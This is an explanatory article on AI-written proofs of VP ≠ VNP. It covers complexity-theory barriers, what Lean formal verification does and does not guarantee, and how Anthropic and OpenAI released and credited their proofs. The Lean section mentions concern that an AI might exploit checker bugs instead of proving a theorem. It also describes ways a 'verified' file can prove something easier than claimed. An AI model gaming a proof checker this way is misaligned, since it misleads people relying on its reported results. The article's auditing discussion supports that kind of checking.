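This rules out most combinatorial arguments because they tend to define a measure of complexity, then show that it is low for functions with small circuits and high for the target function. The measure is usually also high for random functions and easy to compute from a function's whole truth table.

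Diagonalization doesn't follow this pattern. It produces one function that no small circuit computes. The property "differs from this function" is useful but not large, because only one function lacks it. "Has a small circuit" is both useful and large, but trying every circuit takes too long. With 100 inputs and 10,000 gates there are roughly $2^{280{,}000}$ circuits, or $N^{2800}$, and the exponent of $N$ grows with $n$.

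This way of avoiding the barrier has a precedent in Williams's proof that constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number can't solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. Williams assumed that they could and derived a contradiction with a diagonalization theorem. Forbes and colleagues list his proof among the results that circumvent the barrier. They also mention Chow's finding that, under plausible assumptions, proofs with a slightly weaker largeness condition can give superpolynomial bounds.

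It's not clear that the natural proofs barrier applies to VP versus VNP. The barrier requires pseudorandom functions that the circuits in question can compute. The known candidates are Boolean, and arithmetic circuits may be too weak for cryptography.

### Natural proofs for polynomials

Forbes, Shpilka and Volk therefore worked out a version that needs a different assumption. Grochow, Kumar, Saks and Saraf did the same independently in *Towards an algebraic natural proofs barrier via polynomial identity testing* (2017).

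The algebraic version replaces the table of values with a list of coefficients. A polynomial with n variables and degree at most d has $N=\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients, which is about 47 trillion for the 10×10 permanent. An algebraically natural proof needs a nonzero test polynomial T in these N coefficients that vanishes for every polynomial with a small circuit. T's own degree and circuit size must be polynomial in N. Largeness is automatic, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

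Rank methods fit this description, because a suitable subdeterminant of the coefficient table can serve as T, and determinants have small circuits. These methods had come close to proving Valiant's conjecture. For depth-four circuits in which all terms at a gate have the same degree, they gave lower bounds of $(nd)^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$, and any exponent growing faster than √d would have been enough. But the same methods gave high bounds for some polynomials in VP, so they could never reach such an exponent. Forbes and colleagues asked whether this weakness was unavoidable.

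Their barrier assumes that succinct hitting sets exist. A hitting set is a set of points such that every nonzero test with a small circuit is nonzero on at least one of them. It is succinct if the points are coefficient lists of polynomials with small circuits, here of size polynomial in log N. The coefficient lists of easy polynomials form a hitting set exactly when no efficient nonzero T vanishes on all of them, so the barrier and the assumption are equivalent.

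Nobody has proved the assumption. Forbes and colleagues constructed succinct hitting sets for several restricted kinds of test, which is some evidence for it. In *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets*, Chatterjee and Tengse showed under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that the assumption would imply either VP ≠ VNP or a strong lower bound for constant-depth Boolean circuits with threshold gates. Now that VP ≠ VNP has been proved, nothing about threshold circuits follows from this result.

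There is also evidence on the other side. Chatterjee, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Existence of Algebraically Natural Proofs*, found efficient tests for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients are small integers. Over finite fields they need no restriction on the coefficients, and the idea is simple. Small circuits over a finite field are few enough that a modest set H of points, possibly from a larger field with Q elements, hits all their nonzero polynomials. If c is one of the coefficients of f, consider

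$$T(f)=c\prod_{h\in H}\left(1-f(h)^{Q-1}\right).$$

If f is nonzero and has a small circuit, then f(h) ≠ 0 for some h in H. In a field with Q elements, this means $f(h)^{Q-1}=1$, so one factor of T is zero. If f = 0, then c = 0, so T is also zero. But some nonzero polynomials vanish on all of H, and for a suitable choice of c, T is nonzero at one of them.

Over a finite field, VP contains few polynomials, which makes it possible to find efficient tests that vanish on VP. VNP also contains few polynomials, and the tests found this way vanish on them too. They therefore don't help with Valiant's conjecture, because a separation needs a test that vanishes on VP but not on the permanent.

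Over the complex numbers, the November border bounds guarantee such a test. Usefulness and largeness then follow automatically, so constructivity is the only condition that the proofs can violate. Diagonalization gives no reason to expect an efficient test. The obvious way to find a test is to eliminate the constants from a general circuit of the given size, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of constants. Still, nobody has shown that every such test is inefficient. An efficient test extracted from either proof would show that succinct hitting sets don't exist over the complex numbers, and therefore that the algebraic barrier never existed there.

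### Limits on rank methods

*Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (Efremenko, Garg, Oliveira and Wigderson, 2017) proves a different barrier, which applies only to rank arguments but needs no unproved assumption. The barrier concerns tensor rank, the fewest products that add up to a given tensor, where each product has one linear factor from each of d groups of n variables.

A rank method fixes a linear map from tensors to matrices. If the map sends every product to a matrix of rank at most r, and sends the tensor T to a matrix of rank R, then any way of writing T as a sum of products uses at least R/r of them. By the theorem, R/r is at most $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ times a constant that depends only on d.

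The matrix for a general product factors as A·B, with only r columns in A. The entries of A and B are power series in the coefficients of the d linear factors. A term that involves all d factors takes some of them from A and the rest from B. There are $2^d$ ways to divide them, and in each, one side supplies at most ⌊d/2⌋ factors. That side has at most $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ combinations, each of which contributes rank at most r. So R is at most $2^d n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}r$.

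For d = 3 and n = 100, no rank method can prove a lower bound above 800. Yet most tensors of this size have rank above 3,300, because a sum of k products has at most 300k parameters and a tensor has a million entries. A similar limit holds for Waring rank, which counts powers of linear polynomials instead of products. Raz showed that explicit tensors of rank $n^{d(1-o(1))}$, with d growing slowly, would give superpolynomial lower bounds for formulas. Rank methods can't give formula bounds this way, because they can only prove tensor rank bounds up to about the square root of what Raz's result requires.

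Mapping to tensors of some higher degree k instead of to matrices doesn't help much either, according to *More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019). For any fixed d > k, even the best possible bounds for degree k give only trivial bounds for degree d, up to constant factors.

None of this rules out the rank argument in Claude's proof. The theorem is about tensor rank and Waring rank, and Efremenko and colleagues only suggested that their techniques might extend to other models. The theorem also assumes a single linear map that works for every tensor. In a proof with two cases, the rank argument can use the properties assumed in its case, with a matrix that depends on them, and it need not cover the polynomials in the other case.

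The same point applies to algebraically natural proofs. A rank bound that holds for all small circuits gives an efficient test, but one that holds only under a case assumption might not. This is a plausible reason for the case split, though Fortnow's outline is too brief to confirm it.

### Relativization

Diagonalization has its own barrier. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a fixed kind in one step. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P = NP if all computers may use a certain oracle A, while P ≠ NP if they may use another oracle B.

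B is a set of strings, and the hard question is whether it contains any string of n bits. A "yes" answer is easy to check, since a proof only has to name the string. But when n = 100, an algorithm that makes $n^3$ queries checks only a million of about $10^{30}$ strings. We can answer "no" to all its queries, then make its final answer wrong by adding an unqueried n-bit string to B if it says "no" and adding none if it says "yes". Repeating this for every algorithm, with a different n each time, gives B.

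A proof that only simulates algorithms and contradicts their answers still works when the algorithms can query an oracle. Such a proof can't settle P versus NP, because P equals NP relative to some oracles and not others. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in June 2026 that simulation and diagonalization "will not work to settle P v NP". Aaronson and Wigderson extended the barrier to many proofs that replace Boolean formulas with polynomials, but their version is still about Boolean classes such as P and NP.

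Algebraic circuits have a relativization barrier. An algebraic oracle is a family h of polynomials that circuits may use as extra gates. *Lower Bounds in Algebraic Complexity via Symmetry and Homomorphism Polynomials* (2026) defines an oracle gate for a polynomial g as one that takes inputs $t_1,\dots,t_\ell$ and computes $g(t_1,\dots,t_\ell)$, however hard g is. Allowing h gates turns VP and VNP into the classes $\mathrm{VP}^h$ and $\mathrm{VNP}^h$. *On the Structure of Valiant's Complexity Classes* (Bürgisser, 1999) constructs an h for which these two classes are equal. An argument that works unchanged with any oracle gates therefore can't prove VP ≠ VNP.

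At the time, Bürgisser didn't know whether the classes differ for any h. The trick of hiding a string doesn't carry over directly, because polynomials are too rigid. If h has degree at most 1 in each variable, for instance, then outside characteristic 2

$$\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^n}h(e)=2^n\,h\!\left(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12\right),$$

so a single h gate does the work of $2^n$ queries. The November theorem provides an example at once. If h consists only of constants, the extra gates add nothing, and the two classes are just VP and VNP.

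Each of the November proofs must therefore contain a step that fails for Bürgisser's h. That step is probably not the basic diagonalization over constants. The coefficients of h are fixed, so the coefficients of a circuit's output are still polynomials in the circuit's own constants, and the same counting works. The step isn't the existence of a complete family either, since Bürgisser constructed complete families for $\mathrm{VNP}^h$ over infinite fields.

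Steps that depend on a circuit's internal structure are better candidates for what avoids the relativization barrier. Depth reduction, for example, relies on a multiplication gate splitting the degree between its two inputs, which an h gate of high degree needn't do. Rank bounds for restricted circuits rely on how additions and multiplications change a matrix, but a single h gate could change it arbitrarily. In Claude's proof, the rank case may therefore be what avoids relativization, just as the diagonal case avoids the natural proofs barrier. It could also be the compression step that Aaronson sees in both papers, or some special property of the permanent. Aaronson wrote about the proofs again in his post of 25 November but didn't return to this question.

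## What the Lean formalizations check

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a version of their proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean much like code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so errors in the argument are very unlikely. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem in the Lean files is the same as the theorem in the paper, and no human had compared the two when Anthropic released Claude's proof.

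### How Lean checks a proof

In ordinary programming, a type such as "whole number" determines which values a variable can have. Lean treats every mathematical statement as a type whose values are the proofs of that statement. Lean's kernel checks a proof by mechanically verifying that it has the right type.

In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Using a lemma means applying such a function, and the kernel checks that the inputs have the right types. Suppose a lemma about the permanent holds only over fields of characteristic other than 2. The Lean version takes a field, a matrix and a proof that the field's characteristic isn't 2. A step that leaves out this proof fails, so an author can't forget the condition as they could on paper.

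Other steps are computations. Addition of whole numbers in Lean follows two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k+1) = (n+k) + 1. Applying the second rule twice turns 2 + 2 into ((2+0)+1)+1, and the first rule turns this into (2+1)+1, which is 4.

People and AI models write long proofs as shorter commands, which other parts of Lean expand into complete proofs at this level of detail. Those parts can have bugs, and a model can write nonsense, but the kernel checks the complete proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the kernel's length as a couple of thousand lines.

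The elaborator, which translates the author's text into the kernel's language, is outside the kernel but still matters. As the Ethereum Foundation points out in its notes on verified software, a bug in the elaborator can't make a false statement provable. But it can make the kernel check a correct proof of a statement the author didn't intend.

### Axioms and second checkers

Proofs have to start from something. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

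- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one sorts objects into classes, related objects end up in the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from anything that isn't empty.

An author can add further axioms, including false ones. If 2 + 2 = 5 is an axiom, Lean accepts a proof of it. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean only gives a warning. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing everything a theorem assumes. *Introduction to Lean* explains that `sorry` leaves a trace in the finished proof, which this command finds.

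The list of axioms matters because a proof described as "verified" can still depend on unproved assumptions. For example, the package *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, Lean's public package index, is advertised as a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP with "0 sorries, 2 axioms". If either axiom is an assumption beyond Lean's standard axioms, the package proves only that P ≠ NP follows from that assumption, which could be as hard to prove as P ≠ NP itself.

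The kernel could also have a bug. Lean can therefore export a proof to a file so that separately written programs, which are unlikely to share the same bug, can check it again. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that this arrangement worked well for many years, with very few serious bugs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike of bugs in the kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has not seen any do so unless explicitly asked to.

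The number of checkers has since grown to 36. Breitner wrote one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. People used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Rechecking also catches a cruder trick, which is to use a debugging option in Lean to turn off the kernel's check for part of a file. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny used this option to "prove" a contradiction and, from it, that 2 + 2 = 5. The file compiled without errors, and the axiom report was empty. But both programs that Sonny used to recheck the stored proof rejected it.

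### When the statement is wrong

None of these checks can detect a wrong definition. Another of Sonny's files defines a number n as prime if its only divisors are 1 and n, leaving out the usual requirement that n be at least 2. Under this definition 1 is prime, and the file contains a correct proof of that. The proof compiles, uses no suspicious axioms and passes the second checker, so the only way to find the problem is to read the definition.

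The mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a set of tests for AI-written Lean in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on 12 November, eleven days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. His first test is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. He gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

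However, Buzzard's version is false, so nobody could prove it. Sonny's faulty definition is worse because it makes a false claim provable. When a formal theorem has a complete proof, the main risk is therefore that its statement is easier to prove than the intended one.

Buzzard applies this reasoning to a statement that is hard to check by reading. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with its statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would usually be missing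 and the theorem would be false.

That argument is weaker for lower bounds. A lower bound covers all circuits of some kind, so a definition that accidentally excludes some circuits makes the theorem easier to prove.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) describes a Lean theorem that is correct but does not imply P = NP. The code compiles, uses only the standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. It supposedly shows that a method that combines clues at most four pieces at a time solves an NP-complete problem quickly. But the theorem guarantees an answer only if the limit can grow with the problem. With the limit fixed at four, the program returned "undecided" on some small puzzles that have no solution.

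### What could go wrong with VP ≠ VNP

Valiant's conjecture is easy to state formally compared with the classification of finite simple groups. Mathlib, Lean's main math library, contains the permanent and polynomials in many variables. It defines polynomials as formal expressions rather than functions, and the conjecture requires this definition. Arithmetic circuits, VP and VNP need further definitions, but Fortnow covers all three in a few sentences.

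The definition of a circuit contains the most natural trap. The simplest way to describe arithmetic expressions in Lean would be something like this:

```
inductive Circuit (F : Type) (n : ℕ)
  | var   : Fin n → Circuit F n
  | const : F → Circuit F n
  | add   : Circuit F n → Circuit F n → Circuit F n
  | mul   : Circuit F n → Circuit F n → Circuit F n
```

A `Circuit` is then a variable, a constant, or the sum or product of two smaller `Circuit`s. Despite their name, these objects are formulas, because the definition describes trees, in which every use of an intermediate result needs its own copy. The polynomial $(x+y)^4$ has a circuit with three gates but takes seven operations as a tree. To allow reuse, the definition needs something like a numbered list of gates, each of which can refer to any earlier gate.

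With the tree definition, Claude's bound would be a theorem about formulas. It would still be far better than the earlier formula bounds, which were only polynomial, but it would not imply VP ≠ VNP, because a polynomial-size circuit guarantees only a formula of size $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is larger than Claude's bound. The proof could still be long and original, so a reader could not detect the mistake from its difficulty.

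The table lists this slip and four others. None of them comes from the November releases.

| Slip in the Lean text | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Circuits can't reuse intermediate results | The theorem covers only formulas |
| The exponent 1/3 is a quotient of whole numbers | The bound becomes $m^c$, which was already known |
| The constant c may depend on m | A small enough c makes the bound trivial for each m |
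| VNP has no limit on the degree | The family $x^{2^n}$ separates the classes at once |
| No circuit for the permanent fits the definition | Every lower bound is true |

The slip with the exponent is easy to make because Lean treats an exponent as a whole number unless it is marked as real, and whole-number division rounds down, so 1/3 becomes 0. Claude's bound $m^{c(\log m)^{1/3}}$ would then become $m^{c(\log m)^0}=m^c$. With c = 1, this is a bound of more than m gates, which is weaker than the trivial bound of $m^2-1$.

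In the third case, the real theorem is that the bound holds for all large m with a single constant c > 0. If the formal version instead allows a different c for each m, one can always choose c small enough that the bound falls below $m^2-1$.

The fourth slip is to define VNP as sums of polynomials with small circuits, without limiting their degree. VNP then contains the family $x^{2^n}$, whose degree is too high for VP, so the two classes differ for a reason unrelated to the permanent.

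Lean can also help detect such mistakes, because an author can prove simple facts about the new definitions. For example, a proof that $(x+y)^4$ has a circuit of size 3 rules out the tree definition. A tree with three operations has only four leaves, so it can reach degree 4 only if every leaf is a variable and every operation is a multiplication. The result is then a single product of variables, which cannot equal $(x+y)^4$. A formal proof that Ryser's formula gives a circuit for the permanent rules out the last slip in the table.

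To check only the lower bound for the permanent, a reader needs little more than the definitions of circuit, size and permanent. The statement VP ≠ VNP also depends on the definitions of VP and VNP. Its proof uses the fact that the permanent is in VNP, which follows from Ryser's formula, but does not need Valiant's harder theorem that the permanent is VNP-complete.

### Claude's formalization

Claude's formalization is about 73,000 lines of Lean 4 in 324 files. The internal Claude model that found the proof also wrote the paper and the Lean code. According to Faisal, the code verifies the steps of the proof, and continuous integration automatically runs a second checker when the code changes.

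The automatic second check protects against bugs in Lean's kernel and against files that switch the kernel off. It doesn't catch the slips in the table above, because the second checker receives the same definitions as the first.

Faisal doesn't list which of the paper's results appear as separate theorems in Lean, so it's unclear whether the formalization covers the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and border circuits as well as the permanent. A formal theorem about the permanent alone would not verify the claim in the paper's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", because it would not settle the case of characteristic 2.

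Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 quotes the formal definitions of circuits, VP and VNP or names the axioms used. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`. The VP ≠ VNP proof very likely needs no other axioms, and anyone who has built the code can check this with one command.

Buzzard's second test is to compile the code, which can be difficult. When he tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat formalization, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The VP ≠ VNP code is less than a hundredth as long, so it should be much easier for outsiders to compile.

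### OpenAI's formalization

OpenAI's Lean formalization has about 440,000 lines. According to 凤凰网, it covers the lower bound for exact circuits, while the bound for border circuits appears only in the paper. The exact bound is enough to prove the main result, that VP ≠ VNP over every field of characteristic other than 2.

OpenAI's border bound depends on the printed argument alone, because it doesn't follow from the exact bound. A border circuit is an ordinary circuit over a larger field that includes ε, but its output usually equals the permanent only when ε = 0. A theorem about circuits that compute the permanent exactly therefore doesn't cover such a circuit, even if the theorem holds over every field.

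Partial coverage is common in OpenAI's releases. Of the 290 papers with Lean code in the October collection, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Some mismatches are smaller. In October the company announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a basic logic problem must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the Lean code proved a slightly weaker time bound than the paper.

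### What the difference in length means

OpenAI's formalization is about six times as long as Claude's, although its paper is less than half as long. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one (Computational Complexity, September 2026). At 50 lines per printed page, the factor is about 20 for Claude's proof and about 290 for OpenAI's.

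Such a large difference probably comes more from how the models wrote the code than from the mathematics. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a formalization has to prove it unless Mathlib already contains it, and the two proofs may depend on different background results. One model may also have spelled out steps that the other left to Lean's automation, or kept code that the final theorem doesn't use. Determining which of these explanations matters most would require a breakdown of the 440,000 lines.

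The kernel checks every step of both proofs, so their length also doesn't show which is more certain. A longer formalization takes more time and memory to recheck, but not necessarily longer to read, since a reader can skip the proofs and read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example, with 13 million lines of code for a statement that fits on one line. A short formalization can still have a complicated statement. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

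### What people had checked

Anthropic said in the release's README that no human mathematician had checked the proof. It also said that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the printed one, and that only AI readers had compared the two.

AI readers can catch many errors of this kind, including all five in the table above, but they may share blind spots with the model that wrote the text. If that model tends to overlook the difference between a tree and a circuit, other copies of it may too.

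Aaronson sees little reason to doubt the proofs. He wrote the day after the release that the Lean versions certify them to a considerably higher standard than journals normally require. He expected people who deny that AI could solve such problems to raise trivial objections, such as unused Lean code or small differences between the Lean and the prose. He would listen to experts with a real technical objection.

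Aaronson is clearly right about the steps of the argument. Referees rarely check every line of a 70-page paper, and small errors get through. Buzzard mentions that a single sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October collection, none of which had Lean code. A Lean proof with that error would not have compiled unless the error was already in the statement.

But a referee would also read the main theorem and its definitions, and no human had done that when Anthropic released the proof. A constant that differs between the Lean and the prose wouldn't matter, but a Lean definition that excludes the reuse of intermediate results would change the theorem. Checking the theorem and definitions is a much smaller job than refereeing the whole proof, and a complexity theorist who knows Lean could probably do it in a day or two.

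The two releases also provide a partial check on each other. If the companies wrote their definitions separately, both would have to make a mistake for both theorems to become easy. Someone could also try to prove in Lean that the two definitions of a circuit are equivalent, meaning that any circuit under one definition can be converted into one of about the same size under the other. The attempt would expose an accidental mistake in one definition, but not a misunderstanding shared by both.

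As of 25 November, nobody had reported a human check of Claude's proof or its formal statement, according to Naru News. It is unclear whether anyone has completed one since. For similar releases on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements himself but didn't compare them with the papers.

A more thorough example is Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), which appeared on 5 December. It concerns the matrix multiplication result that OpenAI posted on 24 November. OpenAI's status file still lists the Lean code for that result as "unchecked". The auditors rebuilt 592 Lean files from scratch and ran two checkers on all 95,910 definitions and theorems. They also proved in Lean that the objects in one of OpenAI's lower bounds can solve the relevant problem at polynomial size, so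 the bound isn't true merely because no such objects exist.

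## How the proofs were found, released and credited

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs by adding files to their public repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Two days later, Aaronson remarked that the companies no longer bother with press releases and just upload papers. The best public record of who came first is therefore the timestamps of the two uploads.

### Timestamps and priority

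凤凰网 reports when each company merged its files into the main version of its repository. Anthropic did this at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November, and OpenAI did it 3 hours and 47 minutes later, at 09:30. 张's figure of about four hours is this interval, rounded. In San Francisco, where both companies are based, the times were 13:43 and 17:30 on 23 November, so American accounts date both proofs to the 23rd.

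Some accounts give about six hours instead. That doesn't match the time between the two merges, so the figure is either measured from another event or wrong. It may be measured from an earlier upload, since GitHub users can put files on a separate branch before merging them, and anyone can read the branches of a public repository. Aaronson's link to Claude's paper leads to a branch called "vp-vnp", while Fortnow's leads to the main version. Claude's paper may therefore have been readable before 05:43, but no reported timestamp shows when the branch appeared.

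These intervals don't measure how far apart the discoveries were. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's update log dates its result to 6 November, 17 days before the release, but gives no evidence for the date. The date is little use alone in deciding who was first, because neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal reports when Claude found its proof. If Claude found it in October, OpenAI was second even by its own dating. In its README, OpenAI leaves the question of priority entirely to mathematicians.

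To back up its date without revealing the proof, OpenAI could have published a cryptographic hash of the file on 6 November and released the file later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so a match would have shown that the proof existed that day. Galileo and Hooke published anagrams of their discoveries for the same purpose.

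When two independent proofs come out close together, complexity theorists usually share the credit. In 1987, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved the same theorem about memory-limited computation, which is named after both of them and for which they shared the Gödel Prize. Claude's proof was published first, has the larger bound and also covers characteristic 2. It also got attention earlier. Fortnow's post about the result, on the blog he writes with Gasarch, credited only Anthropic even though it appeared almost 17 hours after OpenAI's merge.

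### What the companies disclosed

Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its README, credits the discovery to an internal research version of Claude and says its researchers helped improve the presentation. In its paper, OpenAI mentions only an unnamed internal model and, as 凤凰网 notes, doesn't say whether it is a GPT model.

| | Claude's proof | OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Merge time (UTC) | 21:43 on 23 November | 01:30 on 24 November |
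| Date of discovery | Not reported | 6 November, according to OpenAI |
| Model | Internal research version of Claude | Unnamed internal model |
| Named author | Claude | OpenAI |
| Human help | Presentation | Not reported |
| Running time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Prompts and cost | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI was slightly more forthcoming in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids and described its unreleased model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (Wright 2026, *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*).

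The prompts matter most for judging what the models did on their own. A prompt could state only the conjecture, or it could also suggest splitting the problem with the asymptotic spectrum and finishing one case by diagonalization, in which case a person would have supplied a good part of the idea. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds on its first try is much more capable than one that succeeds once in a thousand tries, even if both produce the same paper.

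"Presentation" can also cover very different amounts of work. OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was initially "completely unreadable", according to a *Science* article that Novaknown cites, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

Anthropic documented one of Claude's earlier discoveries much better. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that led to a new partial result. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

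Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and this time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude working on parts of the task. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 supplied ideas to those two. Another 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going".

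The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress. "Claude discovered the result" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out the 650 failures and the second prompt. The similar sentence in the VP ≠ VNP README could leave out just as much.

### The Fermat run

The best-documented large run is Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion output tokens. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

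Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the research group of Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows which statements each proof depends on. The agents used this graph to decide what to prove next, so they could work in parallel without having to remember the whole project.

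Before proving a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true, which caught several false ones early. They also checked each other's plans. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it depended on a theorem of Ribet that was expected to take months. The second agent found a shortcut for the particular curve in Fermat's Last Theorem, but not for the lemma as written.

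The agents also overestimated how long some tasks would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major theorem of Mazur, but they finished it at 9:40 that evening.

In its separate timeline of the run, Anthropic says that humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. One of Peng's instructions was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

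Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 tokens per line. At that rate, Claude's 73,000-line formalization of VP ≠ VNP would have taken roughly 34 million tokens, and OpenAI's 440,000-line formalization roughly 200 million.

But the Fermat run is only an indication, mainly because the agents had a proof to follow. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies it as a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor of the original proof by Wiles and Taylor. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalize the theorem himself, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP to translate, and the cost of finding one depends on how many ideas fail first.

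One can't simply add a search cost to a formalization cost either. Anthropic writes that Claude has formalized many of its recent results while proving them, and that it seems to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses. If it did this for VP ≠ VNP, the search and the formalization overlapped. The estimate is even less reliable for OpenAI's proof, since the model and probably the setup were different.

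The other documented runs give some idea of what a search can cost:

| Claude's run | Task | Output tokens | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Discovery | 31 million | A goal and encouragement |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Discovery | 14 million | None, according to Anthropic |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | Formalization of a known proof | About 6 billion | Occasional priorities |

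Both discoveries used less than 1% as many tokens as the Fermat run. This doesn't show that discovery generally takes few tokens, because a company has more reason to report the tokens used in a success than those used on problems its model didn't solve.

### Why both proofs came out on the same day

Something similar had happened four weeks earlier. On 26 October, both companies announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding a solution to a list of conditions on n on-off switches, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis says that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Both papers give an algorithm with a running time of

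$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which contradicts the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, both models found their algorithms on 16 October, and both companies waited ten days before announcing them.

Similar abilities explain part of the pattern. If two companies have models of about the same strength and both try the most famous open problems, their models should become able to solve the same problems at about the same time. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an even closer match from July, when an MIT doctoral student and two cryptographers from the University of California system used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways and got two proofs for the same problem.

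But similar abilities would only explain why the proofs came within about a month of each other. If each company had released its proof at a random time in the same 30 days, the chance of the releases being 3 hours and 47 minutes apart or less would be about 1%. So the two releases were probably connected.

A shared literature could bring the discoveries closer together in time. A newly published technique becomes available to every model at once, and in 2026 many new techniques came from the AI companies themselves. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 papers, an event named by *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Both models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days later, and Claude's VP ≠ VNP paper cites an OpenAI manuscript. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026), a short Czech news item, reports that several of the new results share a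 framework based on the geometry of tensors, but doesn't explain which parts they share. However, OpenAI had its own papers before everyone else, which would have given it a head start, so those papers don't explain well why both companies finished on the same day.

OpenAI most likely had a finished or nearly finished proof and published it when it saw Anthropic's. It had very little time to produce one from scratch. At the average speed of the Fermat run, 440,000 lines of Lean would take about nine hours, more than twice the gap between the merges. More agents could write faster, but a model that adapted Claude's paper would also have had little reason to end up with a smaller bound. So OpenAI almost certainly had its own proof before it saw Claude's, although this doesn't confirm the date of 6 November.

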